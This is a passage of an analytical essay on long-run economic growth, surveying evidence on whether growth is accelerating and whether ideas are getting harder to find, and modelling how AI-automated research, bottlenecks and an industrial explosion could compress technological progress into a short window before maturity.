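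The dates move later because growth has not accelerated as these curves require. A curve with *B* = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of over 6% a year in 2019. World output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, which is less than 4% a year. At that rate, the same formula reaches infinity 50 years after 2019, in the late 2060s. In Roodman's tests, output since 1990 has also been lower than his model would have predicted from earlier data, although output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher.

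### One curve or several

Hanson instead models past growth as a series of eras, each with a steady growth rate. In his preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting and every 909 years under farming, which became dominant around 4900 BC. Industry has a doubling time of 6.3 years, but the transition to it is gradual. The model has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best accelerating curve, but it also has more adjustable parameters than that curve.

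Each era grew over a hundred times faster than the one before. If growth sped up that much again, output would double every one to three weeks. Under most of the assumptions Hanson considers, the change would come within about a century of when he wrote. He thinks growth this fast would reach physical limits within a few decades at most. Nearly all the growth that ever happens could then take place in less than a human lifetime.

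This forecast relies on only two past transitions and on doubtful data. One of Hanson's few prehistoric figures is a population of half a million between 1 million and 500,000 BC, but Roodman repeated the original calculation and got 9.65 million. Hanson's model also implied that growth would keep speeding up, with the doubling time falling towards 6.3 years. He estimated the doubling time at about 15 years when he wrote, and it has since lengthened.

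In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argues that the data are too poor to support a long history of accelerating growth. The economist Michael Kremer's classic 1993 population series uses the same main source as Roodman's. As far as Garfinkel can tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC go back to one speculative paragraph in a much older book. He thinks a single jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well.

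A commenter below the essay accepts that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are unreliable. A 50% error in the population estimate for AD 1 would be enough to remove the apparent acceleration. But the commenter points out that growth sped up gradually after 1500, when the data are much better. A model with separate eras also has more parameters, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. Roodman adds, in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, that the growth rate need not rise in full proportion to output, as it does in Kremer's theory, because any *B* above zero eventually leads to infinite output. Karnofsky concludes in *A note on historical economic growth* that accelerating growth is a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the data.

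Some economists doubt that even modern productivity grows exponentially. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that total factor productivity rises by roughly equal amounts rather than equal percentages, and that these amounts increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports that this model also matches professional forecasts better than exponential growth does. On this view, percentage growth gradually declines unless the amounts increase again.

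Although these curves describe much the same past, they imply completely different futures. The choice between them depends on what caused the earlier accelerations and whether those causes still operate.

### Signs that progress is getting harder

Research has expanded enormously since the 1930s, but productivity has not grown any faster. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measure the contrast with a simple equation:

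growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research productivity for the United States as a whole by dividing the growth of total factor productivity by the effective number of researchers. It estimates that number by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the earnings of college-educated men. The effective number of researchers rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while growth slowed somewhat, so research productivity fell 41-fold. The paper finds similar declines in narrower fields.

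| Area | Fall in research productivity per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | 5.1% | 14 years |
| Computer chips | 6.8% | 10 years |
| Crop yields | about 5% | 14 years |
| Deaths from cancer and heart disease | about 5% | 14 years |
| Individual firms, on average | about 10% | 7 years |

Doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, crop yields rose by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on them grew 6-fold to 24-fold, depending on the crop.

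The figure for the whole economy, which includes new fields, fell as well, so opening up new fields as old ones ran dry, as when electricity followed steam, did not prevent the decline. FORRT's *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, an entry in a database of replications, records a 2020 study that found the same pattern outside the United States, in China and Germany. Clancy's *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, reports considerable agreement about what the data show.

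Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage, so their 41-fold fall does not mean that a researcher has one forty-first as many ideas in the everyday sense. They say a more accurate title for their paper would be about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. If productivity has instead risen by equal amounts since 1930, as Philippon believes, the fall is still a steep 23-fold. Steady growth has depended on an ever larger number of researchers, and the size of the human population limits how many there can be.

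The economist Robert Gordon thinks the best years of technological progress are over. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he describes 1870–1970 as a special century, in which electricity, running water, cars and other inventions transformed daily life in ways that could happen only once. He thinks progress since then has been narrower, mainly in entertainment, communication and computing. As Bloom and colleagues note, he regards the fast productivity growth of 1996–2004 as a temporary blip. If Gordon is right, the window may have been a single century that ended before AGI. But the fact that households already have running water is little evidence about whether equally important inventions remain. The blog essay *Draft for comment* contrasts Gordon's view with that of the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects the slowdown to pass.

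Newer studies cast doubt on whether ideas have become scarcer. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) tracked patents across all US firms for 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research spending had risen. Asterisk, discussing a 2025 version of the paper, puts the rise at 50% since 1977, though the data are too variable to be sure of any increase. Because firms might be patenting smaller advances, Fort and colleagues also counted breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. They found that the number of breakthrough patents per research dollar had tripled.

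In their data, firms that patent more still become more productive, but the rest of firms' growth has declined. Asterisk attributes this decline to markets, citing evidence that less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, also finds that firms' returns to research have risen sharply. It concludes that new products make rivals' technology obsolete faster. A firm can then profit from research partly at its rivals' expense, which adds less to economy-wide productivity.

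These results weaken the claim that researchers are running out of ideas, but they don't refute Bloom and colleagues. A research dollar could yield as many patents as before while each patent adds a smaller percentage to total productivity. The newer data also begin in the 1970s, and by Bloom and colleagues' figures, research productivity had already fallen about fivefold between the 1930s and the 1960s. Later changes in markets therefore can't explain the whole decline. To the extent that they did cause the slowdown, though, it is weak evidence about how much is left to discover, and better policy could reverse it.

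### How falling fertility could halt innovation

If progress needs ever more researchers, a shrinking population is a serious problem. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson assumes that the rate of innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy. He expects the population to peak in about thirty years and then fall, and the economy to shrink with it. Innovation would then almost stop until well after fertility recovered, perhaps many centuries later.

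To estimate how much innovation would come first, he imagines two economies that start at the same size. One doubles every *D* years forever, and the other halves every *H* years. With starting output set at 1 a year, the shrinking economy produces a finite total even over infinite time:

∫₀^∞ 2^(−*t*/*H*) d*t* = *H*/ln 2.

After *T* years the growing economy has produced

∫₀^*T* 2^(*t*/*D*) d*t* = (*D*/ln 2)(2^(*T*/*D*) − 1).

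Setting these equal gives 2^(*T*/*D*) = 1 + *H*/*D*, and therefore

*T* = *D* log₂(1 + *H*/*D*).

All the innovation of the endless decline thus equals what *T* more years of growth would have brought. World output has doubled about every 23.9 years since 1980. If women had 1.48 children each on average, population would halve every 60 years. With *D* = 23.9 and *H* = 60,

*T* = 23.9 × log₂(3.51) ≈ 43.3 years.

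Adding the 30 years before the peak gives 73.3 years' worth of innovation. These are years at the pace of a growing economy, so the discoveries would be spread over a much longer period. It would take 60 years to make half of the discoveries that come after the peak.

| Children per woman | Population halves every | Innovation after the peak | Total from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 years | 28.0 years' worth | 58.0 years' worth |
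| 1.48 | 60 years | 43.3 years' worth | 73.3 years' worth |
| 1.68 | 120 years | 61.9 years' worth | 91.9 years' worth |

The total is not very sensitive to fertility, since a fourfold change in the halving time raises it by less than 60%. Its size relative to past progress depends on the measure. If innovation had always doubled every 23.9 years, the number of innovations would eventually reach about 8.4 times today's, with 88% of them still to come. But in proportional terms, 73.3 years' worth of progress is only about three doublings of world output, compared with more than 15 since 10,000 BC.

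The weakest assumption is that innovation depends so directly on the size of the economy. One reader objected that innovation historically made population growth possible, and that better institutions could produce more innovation from far fewer people. Kenny (2023), in *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking*, also expects the supply of potential innovators to peak, and notes that researchers are getting older and take longer to master existing knowledge, but he predicts a considerable slowdown rather than a halt. However, if keeping growth steady requires research effort to double every 13 years, as The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports from Bloom and colleagues' findings, a shrinking economy would do even worse at raising productivity.

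Hanson allows that innovation could continue if human-level AI becomes cheap enough to replace the missing people before the decline goes too far, though he thought this would be quite a challenge in the time available. AI has advanced so quickly since then that continued innovation now looks at least as likely as the pause.

If the pause did happen, it would end a short window of progress before technology reached maturity, and research could resume once fertility recovered. A regime might face few technological surprises for centuries, but it could not rely on that lasting forever.

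### Why the past cannot reveal the share still to come

Recent centuries would contain most recorded discoveries even if nearly all progress still lay ahead. Suppose the number of important discoveries doubles every 20 years, as in Price's figures. At any date, half of all discoveries so far will be less than 20 years old, and 97% will be less than a century old. A chronology compiled halfway through such a period of growth would have the same concentration of recent discoveries as one compiled at the end, so the concentration can't be used to tell whether most discoveries have already happened.

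Technological progress has not always come at an even pace, and the evidence on research productivity makes it risky to assume that recent growth will continue without much more research effort. But neither finding shows how much progress there will be in total. After modelling 12,000 years of economic history, Roodman wrote that he did not know whether most technological advance lies behind us or ahead.

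## What growth models predict if AI does the research

If steady progress takes ever more research effort, a shrinking human population will eventually struggle to supply it. AI that could do research would ease that limit, because its owners could run more copies by adding chips. Several recent papers estimate how much faster progress would become, using an existing economic equation that links research effort to the pace of progress.

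### The research equation

Most of these papers start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Leaving out a constant that only sets the units, it is

growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ × *A*^(−β).

*A* is the level of technology, usually measured by total factor productivity. *R* is research effort, the amount of thinking humans and AI devote to discovery each year, adjusted for quality.

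The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the pace of progress. If λ is 0.75, doubling effort raises the pace by only 68%, because people working at the same time sometimes make the same discovery. The exponent β (beta) accounts for diminishing returns to research, meaning that each step tends to take more effort than the last. If β is 2.4, the same research effort produces 81% less growth once technology is twice as good.

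Following Bloom and colleagues, MacAskill and Moorhouse use these values of λ and β in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They also assume that research effort normally grows by 4% a year. The equation then gives steady progress of 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year, which makes technology about 3.5 times as productive after a century. If research effort stopped growing, progress would gradually slow towards zero.

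### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of such progress into ten years would take about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. In their calculation, effort immediately jumps 21.5-fold, which makes progress ten times faster, and then grows by 40% a year instead of 4% to maintain that pace. But effort grows only 29-fold in ten years at 40%, less than the 50-fold growth from a century at 4%. Matching that 50-fold growth raises the total to about 1,100 times.

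A sudden jump is also unlikely. If research effort instead grows at a constant rate throughout the decade, the requirement is easy to derive. The research equation implies that *A*^β increases each year by an amount proportional to *R*^λ. On the normal path, where research effort grows at rate *n*, a century multiplies *A*^β by e^(100λ*n*). If effort grows at a faster rate γ (gamma) for ten years, *A*^β is multiplied by 1 + (*n*/γ)(e^(10λγ) − 1). The decade contains a century of progress when the two are equal:

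1 + (*n*/γ)(e^(10λγ) − 1) = e^(100λ*n*).

The exponent β cancels out. It affects how much a century of normal progress achieves, but not how much extra effort is needed to fit that progress into a decade. The table uses *n* = 4%, and its last column shows the result if research effort grew by a factor of 10⁷ (ten million) over the decade.

| λ | Growth in research effort needed for a century in a decade | Progress from a 10⁷-fold increase |
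|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 900-fold | about 310 years' worth |
| 0.75 | about 2,700-fold | about 280 years' worth |
| 0.5 | about 27,000-fold | about 220 years' worth |

The 10⁷-fold increase is MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case for the decade after AI first matches the research effort of all human researchers. They assume that training runs have stopped growing by then, but that software efficiency still improves 2.5-fold a year and the computing power available to run AI doubles every year. AI research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, compared with their estimate of at least 25-fold a year now. The physical limits on effective compute would allow growth of far more than seven orders of magnitude.

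They report that this case would produce over 300 years' worth of progress and make technology about 50 times as productive. With their values of λ and β, the formula gives 280 years' worth and a 33-fold gain. They probably got higher figures by calculating in yearly steps, which ignores how much harder research becomes during each year. That method gives a 49-fold gain.

The estimate therefore holds under a wide range of assumptions about duplicated work. Even if λ is only 0.5, the conservative case supplies several hundred times the effort needed for a century of progress in a decade. But the returns diminish quickly. In the aggressive case, research effort grows 10¹⁴-fold, which yields about 660 years' worth of progress at λ = 0.75. Another ten-millionfold increase in effort adds only 380 years' worth.

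AI might duplicate more or less work than humans do. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a study suggesting that about half of the apparent duplication among humans reflects lower average ability, because the best researchers enter a field first and weaker ones join as it grows. Copies of an AI would not get worse as their number grew, so λ might be closer to 1. But copies of the same model may tend to have the same ideas. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites an analysis of papers published between 1980 and 2025 in which scientists who adopted AI published three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by almost 5%.

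### Whether AI progress would speed itself up

The calculation above takes the growth of AI research effort as given. Effort could grow much faster in an intelligence explosion, in which AI improving AI drives very fast AI progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) applies the research equation to AI software alone. *A* now stands for software quality, and the number of chips stays fixed.

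Once AI does all the research on AI, a developer whose software becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Research effort is then proportional to *A*, and the equation becomes

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(λ−β).

Economists compare λ and β using the ratio *r* = λ/β. If *r* is greater than 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster, but if it is less than 1, progress fades even though AI does all the work.

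Chan and colleagues rely on a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of *r* are between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research. These estimates are very uncertain, with 90% intervals of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last interval excludes values below 1.

Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. At the start, Chan and colleagues assume, software quality doubles every 4.5 months. Nine doublings would take

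4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what once took a year would take about five weeks.

An average λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, whereas duplicated work should make the pace less than double. The speed-up depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio. If λ were 0.75 and *r* stayed the same, a tenfold speed-up would take about two and a half years instead of 17 months. That is still very fast, but the 17-month figure is only a rough estimate.

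The estimates of *r* could be too high or too low. The data come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, and some software improvements may have worked only because of that growth. If so, *r* would be lower with a fixed number of chips. The estimates also omit most improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and including them would raise *r*. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of authors on published papers, a rough proxy for work done largely inside companies.

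A deeper problem is that the equation assumes enough mediocre researchers can match one brilliant researcher. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, on that assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates the efficiency of AI at research tasks it can already do from its capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Improving efficiency alone leaves research limited by the tasks only humans can do, while improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks without adding any AI labour.

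In this model, an intelligence explosion requires *r* to exceed 1 for both efficiency and capability. Tadepalli estimates *r* at 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Both exceed 1 in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty, and published estimates of it differ tenfold.

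In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without full automation. They measure AI on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point made AI research at least 15% more productive. From the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they estimate a gain of about 9% per point, though it has been rising. This estimate is very rough, but it was only a little below the threshold when they wrote in September 2026.

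### From better AI to better technology

An intelligence explosion would not necessarily bring equally fast progress in everything else. For the whole economy, λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, so *r* is only 0.31. General technological progress would therefore not sustain its own acceleration, even if every gain in productivity brought a proportional gain in research effort. It would need AI to keep adding research effort, and it would slow down when that effort stopped growing.

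AI might also become extremely good at improving its own software while its usefulness elsewhere grows slowly for lack of data. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI write better algorithms, from broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. A computer can check within hours whether a new algorithm runs faster, but it may take years to learn whether a new drug or business strategy works.

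Even AI research could speed up in short spurts. If training requires two processes and AI improves only one, the other soon accounts for nearly all of the cost, and further improvements to the first save little. Cunningham and colleagues also note that some algorithms may already be close to their maximum efficiency.

Chan and colleagues concede that even AI far more capable than humans might not greatly accelerate technology, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory approval all take time. How much AI speeds up technology therefore depends heavily on bottlenecks, the inputs or tasks that hold back the whole process however fast the rest improves.

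### Tasks that stay slow

A bottleneck can sharply limit how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a project takes eight months of thinking followed by two months of laboratory work. If AI makes the thinking instantaneous, the project still takes two months, which is five times as fast as before. Better AI can't make it any faster unless the laboratory work also speeds up.

According to Bazzichi and colleagues, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used a model of the whole economy in 2017 to show that automating research could in principle make growth explode, but that growth remains limited by whatever is essential and hard to improve. As automated work becomes cheap, the tasks that improve slowly take up a rising share of total costs, so further progress in the tasks that improve quickly has less and less effect.

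Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the slow tasks "weak links". A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a human still has to decide which matrix to invert or which hypothesis to test. Jones observes that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. He thinks it quite possible that AI will accelerate growth, but the large gains would be delayed because most weak links would have to be automated first.

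In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) test the idea against American economic data and find that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than workers'. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving work from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by the two economists, attributes about half of past growth to automation. Yet growth has stayed close to 2% a year for 150 years, so extensive automation can occur without explosive growth.

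Two economists who modeled automation by AI project modest effects. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that in their projections output is only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. The results depend on how quickly automation spreads. Bayesian Investor, a blogger, reports in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in their fastest scenario, which assumes that every task improves as quickly as computer chips have. He expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will happen sooner than the economists assume.

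How much a weak link matters depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). At σ = 0, tasks must be done in fixed proportions, as in the laboratory example. Jones and Tonetti assume a value below 1, which means that no amount of one task can fully replace another. In Tadepalli's model, if humans must still do a share *s* of research tasks, even unlimited AI can raise research effort by a factor of at most

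*s*^(−1/(1−σ)).

The table applies this formula to research in general. At λ = 0.75, fitting a century of progress into a decade requires a 2,700-fold increase in research effort. The last column shows what share of research AI must take over to make that increase possible.

| σ | Maximum increase if AI does 90% of tasks | Share AI must do for a 2,700-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10-fold | 99.96% |
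| 0.5 | 100-fold | 98% |
| 0.61 | about 370-fold | 95% |
| 0.83 | about 760,000-fold | 74% |

Tadepalli takes 0.61 as the most likely value for AI research and 0 to 0.83 as the plausible range. For most of that range, Jones is right that AI must take over nearly all research tasks first. If AI did 90% of them, a decade could still bring far less than a century's worth of progress.

The main reply is that the last tasks need not stay slow for long. Tom Davidson and three co-authors argued in 2026 that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In their model, progress in one of many fields of technology helps the others. Each number in a table, or matrix, measures how strongly one field's level of technology affects another's rate of improvement. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of these links, exceeds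 1.

A hypothetical example shows why links between fields matter. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the yearly improvement in software by 0.6% and in chips by 0.5%, while a 1% improvement in chips raises the yearly improvement in chips by 0.6% and in software by 0.5%. Neither field could keep accelerating alone, because 0.6 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1%, the yearly improvement in each rises by 1.1%, which is more than 1%, so together they accelerate.

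The same reasoning applies to tasks that only humans can do. In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over all research, but an explosion can occur if the human share shrinks quickly enough. Tadepalli estimates that AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human work each time the length of task it can complete doubles. The estimate uses software and research tasks that the evaluation group METR timed human experts on. Nobody knows whether the hardest parts of research follow that pattern, and Chan and colleagues say there is no data on which tasks will remain difficult to automate.

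The two sides disagree more about the pace of automation than about the mathematics. Jones and Tonetti base their projections on decades in which machines took over work gradually. That history is good evidence about a world where AI spreads as earlier machines did, but weaker evidence about what follows AGI, because human labour would then no longer be a bottleneck and the remaining bottlenecks would be physical.

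Even if weak links delayed the surge until after 2100, it could still happen in a very short window.

### Experiments, computing power and waiting time

Research uses equipment and experiments as well as thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse model research effort as *C*^0.7 × *P*^0.3, where *C* is thinking and *P* is physical labour and equipment. The 0.7 comes from the share of American research spending that goes to labour. If *P* did not grow, a century's worth of progress in a decade would require about 80,000 times as much thinking, instead of 2,700 times as much. A 10⁷-fold increase in thinking would still produce roughly 170 years' worth of progress.

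This formula favors fast progress because it assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. If σ were 0.5 and the cost shares stayed the same, even unlimited thinking could raise research effort only 3.3-fold. Progress would then be at most 2.5 times as fast as now, while a century of progress in a decade requires ten times the current pace. The estimate depends far more on whether thinking can replace experiments than on whether AI research effort grows by a factor of 10⁷ or 10¹⁴.

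MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to think that more thinking can often make up for fewer experiments. AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing the best possible experiments and analysing the results, and it could also run simulations. They estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years to determine as many protein structures as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted in one year. But AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had already determined, so even this favourable case depended on experiments.

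They also point out that overall progress is an average over fields, so it could be very fast even if particle physics stood still. This is a good reply about total progress, but it gives less support to the expectation of technological maturity within the decade, because maturity requires the slow fields to finish too.

Some steps also have to happen in sequence, so more researchers cannot speed them up. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a model in which the pace of progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. If effort grows 10⁷-fold over the decade, progress is about 13 times as fast by the end. They accept that the case for a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clear. Because progress speeds up gradually, the decade yields only about 70 years' worth, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

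AI research has its own bottlenecks, including the computing power needed to test new algorithms by training models with them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only a tenth of its research computing power in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited evidence suggests that software improvements alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would reduce the computing power that experiments need, but they would also raise the effective size of the training runs that the experiments have to imitate. Small experiments may be informative enough to avoid this problem, but nobody outside the AI companies has the data to tell.

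Time is also a bottleneck, since a large training run can take three months or more. Standard models in which *r* exceeds 1 predict infinite technology at a finite date, much like Roodman's curve for world output. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, proves that this requires infinitely many feedback cycles in a finite time, so the length of a cycle would have to shrink toward zero. If every cycle took at least three months, at most 40 could fit into a decade. Growth could still be faster than exponential if each cycle brought a larger proportional gain than the last, but technology could not become infinite at a finite date.

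### The industrial explosion

Physical bottlenecks would weaken if AI could also build the laboratories, chip factories and power stations. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an "industrial explosion", a rapid and sustained increase in industrial growth, once robots can do nearly all skilled physical work.

Machines have so far needed people to run them. A factory owner who doubles the machines but not the workers gets less than twice the output, so building more machines brings diminishing returns. Robots that can do the workers' jobs remove that limit. Factories can then make the robots and parts for more factories, and doubling everything doubles output. If the larger population of AIs also improves the technology, output more than doubles and growth speeds up.

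MacAskill and Moorhouse use the price of a robot to illustrate how fast the number of robots could grow. A good humanoid robot costs about $100,000. It could work about five times as many hours as an employee paid $50,000 a year, so it might do $250,000 worth of work a year. With power, computing and repairs costing $25,000 a year, it would pay for itself in under six months. If owners spent all the proceeds on more robots, the number could double about twice a year.

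That calculation assumes robots as skilled as people, which do not yet exist, and it values their work at today's wages. As robots multiplied, the price of their work would fall and the returns would shrink. An estimate based on factory construction gives slower growth. If automated factories could copy themselves in two years and devoted three-quarters of their capacity to doing so, their number would double roughly every two and a half years. Fruit flies can double their total mass in under a week, which shows that complex self-copying systems can grow much faster, though the need for planning permission could slow factory construction.

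In the pessimistic case above, where σ is 0.5 and thinking is unlimited, a century of progress in a decade would require equipment and experiments to grow about 630-fold over the ten years, doubling every 13 months. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, which would be just enough if research equipment grew as fast as everything else. In this case, a century of progress in a decade could not happen without an industrial explosion.

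If AI automates thinking years before robots automate physical work, technology may therefore advance only a few times faster at first, then much faster as factories multiply. AI companies could start part of this process earlier by spending their rising revenue on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model and note that companies already do it, although much of the money so far has come from investors rather than sales.

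### What the models leave out

The models are much better at predicting how fast a surge would be than how much technology it would leave undiscovered. In the research equation, *A* is an index of productivity with no upper limit, so it cannot show what share of all possible technology people have found. The 280 years' worth of progress in the conservative case would be enough to reach technological maturity if only 250 years' worth remained, but not if 10,000 years' worth did.

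Economists also estimate β from data on normal growth and then assume that it stays constant. This assumption must fail near technological maturity, because research cannot find technologies that do not exist. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, but nobody knows when. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), likewise expects self-reinforcing growth to level off in an S-shaped curve, as it usually does in nature. It adds that even superintelligence might be unable to cure ageing or rearrange matter at will.

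A slowdown after the surge would also be ambiguous. Suppose research effort grows 10⁷-fold over the decade and then stays at that level. With λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, technology improves by about 50% a year at the end of the surge. Ten years later the rate is below 4%, and after 32 years it is back to today's 1.25%, even though AI is still doing ten million times as much research as humans did before. Progress slows because research has become so difficult, which would happen however many technologies remained to be found.

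## The argument that most discovery comes later

In *Will the vast majority of technological progress happen in the longterm future?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vasco Grilo argues that most technological progress will probably come long after superintelligent AI arrives, because most thinking will happen then. This would be a strong argument against a short window if thinking stayed equally productive, but it gets weaker as discoveries get harder to make.

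### From more thinking to more progress

Grilo starts from the idea that effective thinking causes technological progress. Effective thinking is the amount of thinking or computation, adjusted for quality, which is roughly research effort. Most effective thinking will happen after superintelligent AI exists. Before looking at other evidence, Grilo therefore considers it very unlikely that the vast majority of progress will come soon after superintelligence.

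The post responds to MacAskill's 2022 argument that the present might be an unusually influential time, partly because the economy cannot grow this fast for much longer. Grilo agrees that people are more likely to hit on a critical technology, such as a very dangerous weapon, when technology is advancing quickly. But he doesn't think progress has to end when growth does. Even if the amount of thinking per year stopped rising, people and AIs would keep thinking and could find better ways to use that thinking. He accepts, though, that progress will tend to zero as technology approaches physical limits.

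If civilisation survives and keeps doing research, it is hard to dispute that most thinking will happen later. The inference that most progress will also happen later is weaker. It depends on an hour of thought in the distant future being about as likely to produce something new as an hour today, which diminishing returns to research make doubtful.

### A surge followed by a million flat years

Suppose each tenfold increase in cumulative research effort (all the effort up to a given date) produces the same amount of progress. The research equation implies this when progress means proportional gains in productivity and researchers never duplicate each other's work.

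Let research effort be one unit a year now, after growing by 4% a year for a long time. All past effort then adds up to 1/0.04 = 25 units. Over the next ten years, effort rises 10⁷-fold, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case. A constant growth rate over that decade would be ln(10⁷)/10 = 1.61 per year, so the decade adds

(10⁷ − 1)/1.61 ≈ 6.2 million units.

Cumulative effort therefore goes from 25 units to 6.2 million, which is

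log₁₀(6.2 million/25) ≈ 5.4 tenfold rises.

After the surge, effort stays flat at ten million units a year. Over the next thousand years, this adds ten billion units, enough for another 3.2 tenfold increases in total effort. Over a million years, it adds ten trillion units, for 6.2 tenfold increases since the end of the surge.

The civilisation thus goes through 11.6 tenfold rises in all, 47% of them in the first ten years. Less than a millionth of its thinking happens in that decade. In this example, Grilo is right that most of the thinking comes later, but only a little more than half of the progress does.

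That later progress is also extremely slow. At the old pace, with effort growing by 4% a year, a tenfold rise takes 58 years. The decade therefore brings about as much progress as 310 years at that pace, and the following million years bring about as much as 360. Counting from the end of the surge, the first tenfold rise is complete in less than six years, the third after about 620 years and the sixth after about 620,000.

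Other assumptions change the decade's share, but not drastically:

- If researchers duplicate some work (λ = 0.75), the share is 37%.
- If effort rises only a thousandfold in the decade, perhaps because slow experiments hold it back, the share is 23%.
- If effort later grows another billionfold as the civilisation spreads through space, that adds at most nine tenfold rises, so the share is at least 26%.
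- Over ten thousand years instead of a million, the share is 56%.

A ceiling makes much more difference. Suppose there is nothing left to find after seven more tenfold rises. The seventh requires cumulative effort of 25 × 10⁷ = 250 million units. The surge supplies 6.2 million of these, and the rest take about 24 years at ten million a year. The civilisation would reach technological maturity less than 35 years from now.

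| Tenfold rises still possible | Time from the end of the surge to the last one | Share of them in the decade |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 years | 90% |
| 7 | 24 years | 77% |
| 8 | 250 years | 67% |
| 9 | 2,500 years | 60% |
| 10 | 25,000 years | 54% |

In every row, most of the remaining progress happens within the decade, but each extra tenfold rise makes the wait for maturity about ten times longer. People who disagree only slightly about the ceiling could therefore disagree about whether maturity is decades or millennia away. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's value of β, seven tenfold rises would make technology about 800 times as productive as it is now, and ten would make it about 15,000 times as productive. Neither figure is obviously too high or too low. Computing could improve by far more than that before it reached physical limits, and electric motors by far less.

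Clancy, in *What if we could automate invention?*, describes a similar slowdown using the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they can harness. In his simplified model, each tenfold increase in energy takes twice as many years of inventors' work as the one before. If the number of inventors stays constant, each step also takes twice as long as the last. If the next step took a century, the tenth would take 51,200 years. Clancy notes that adding a maximum level of technology to the model would change nothing until civilisation reached it.

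### How quickly returns diminish

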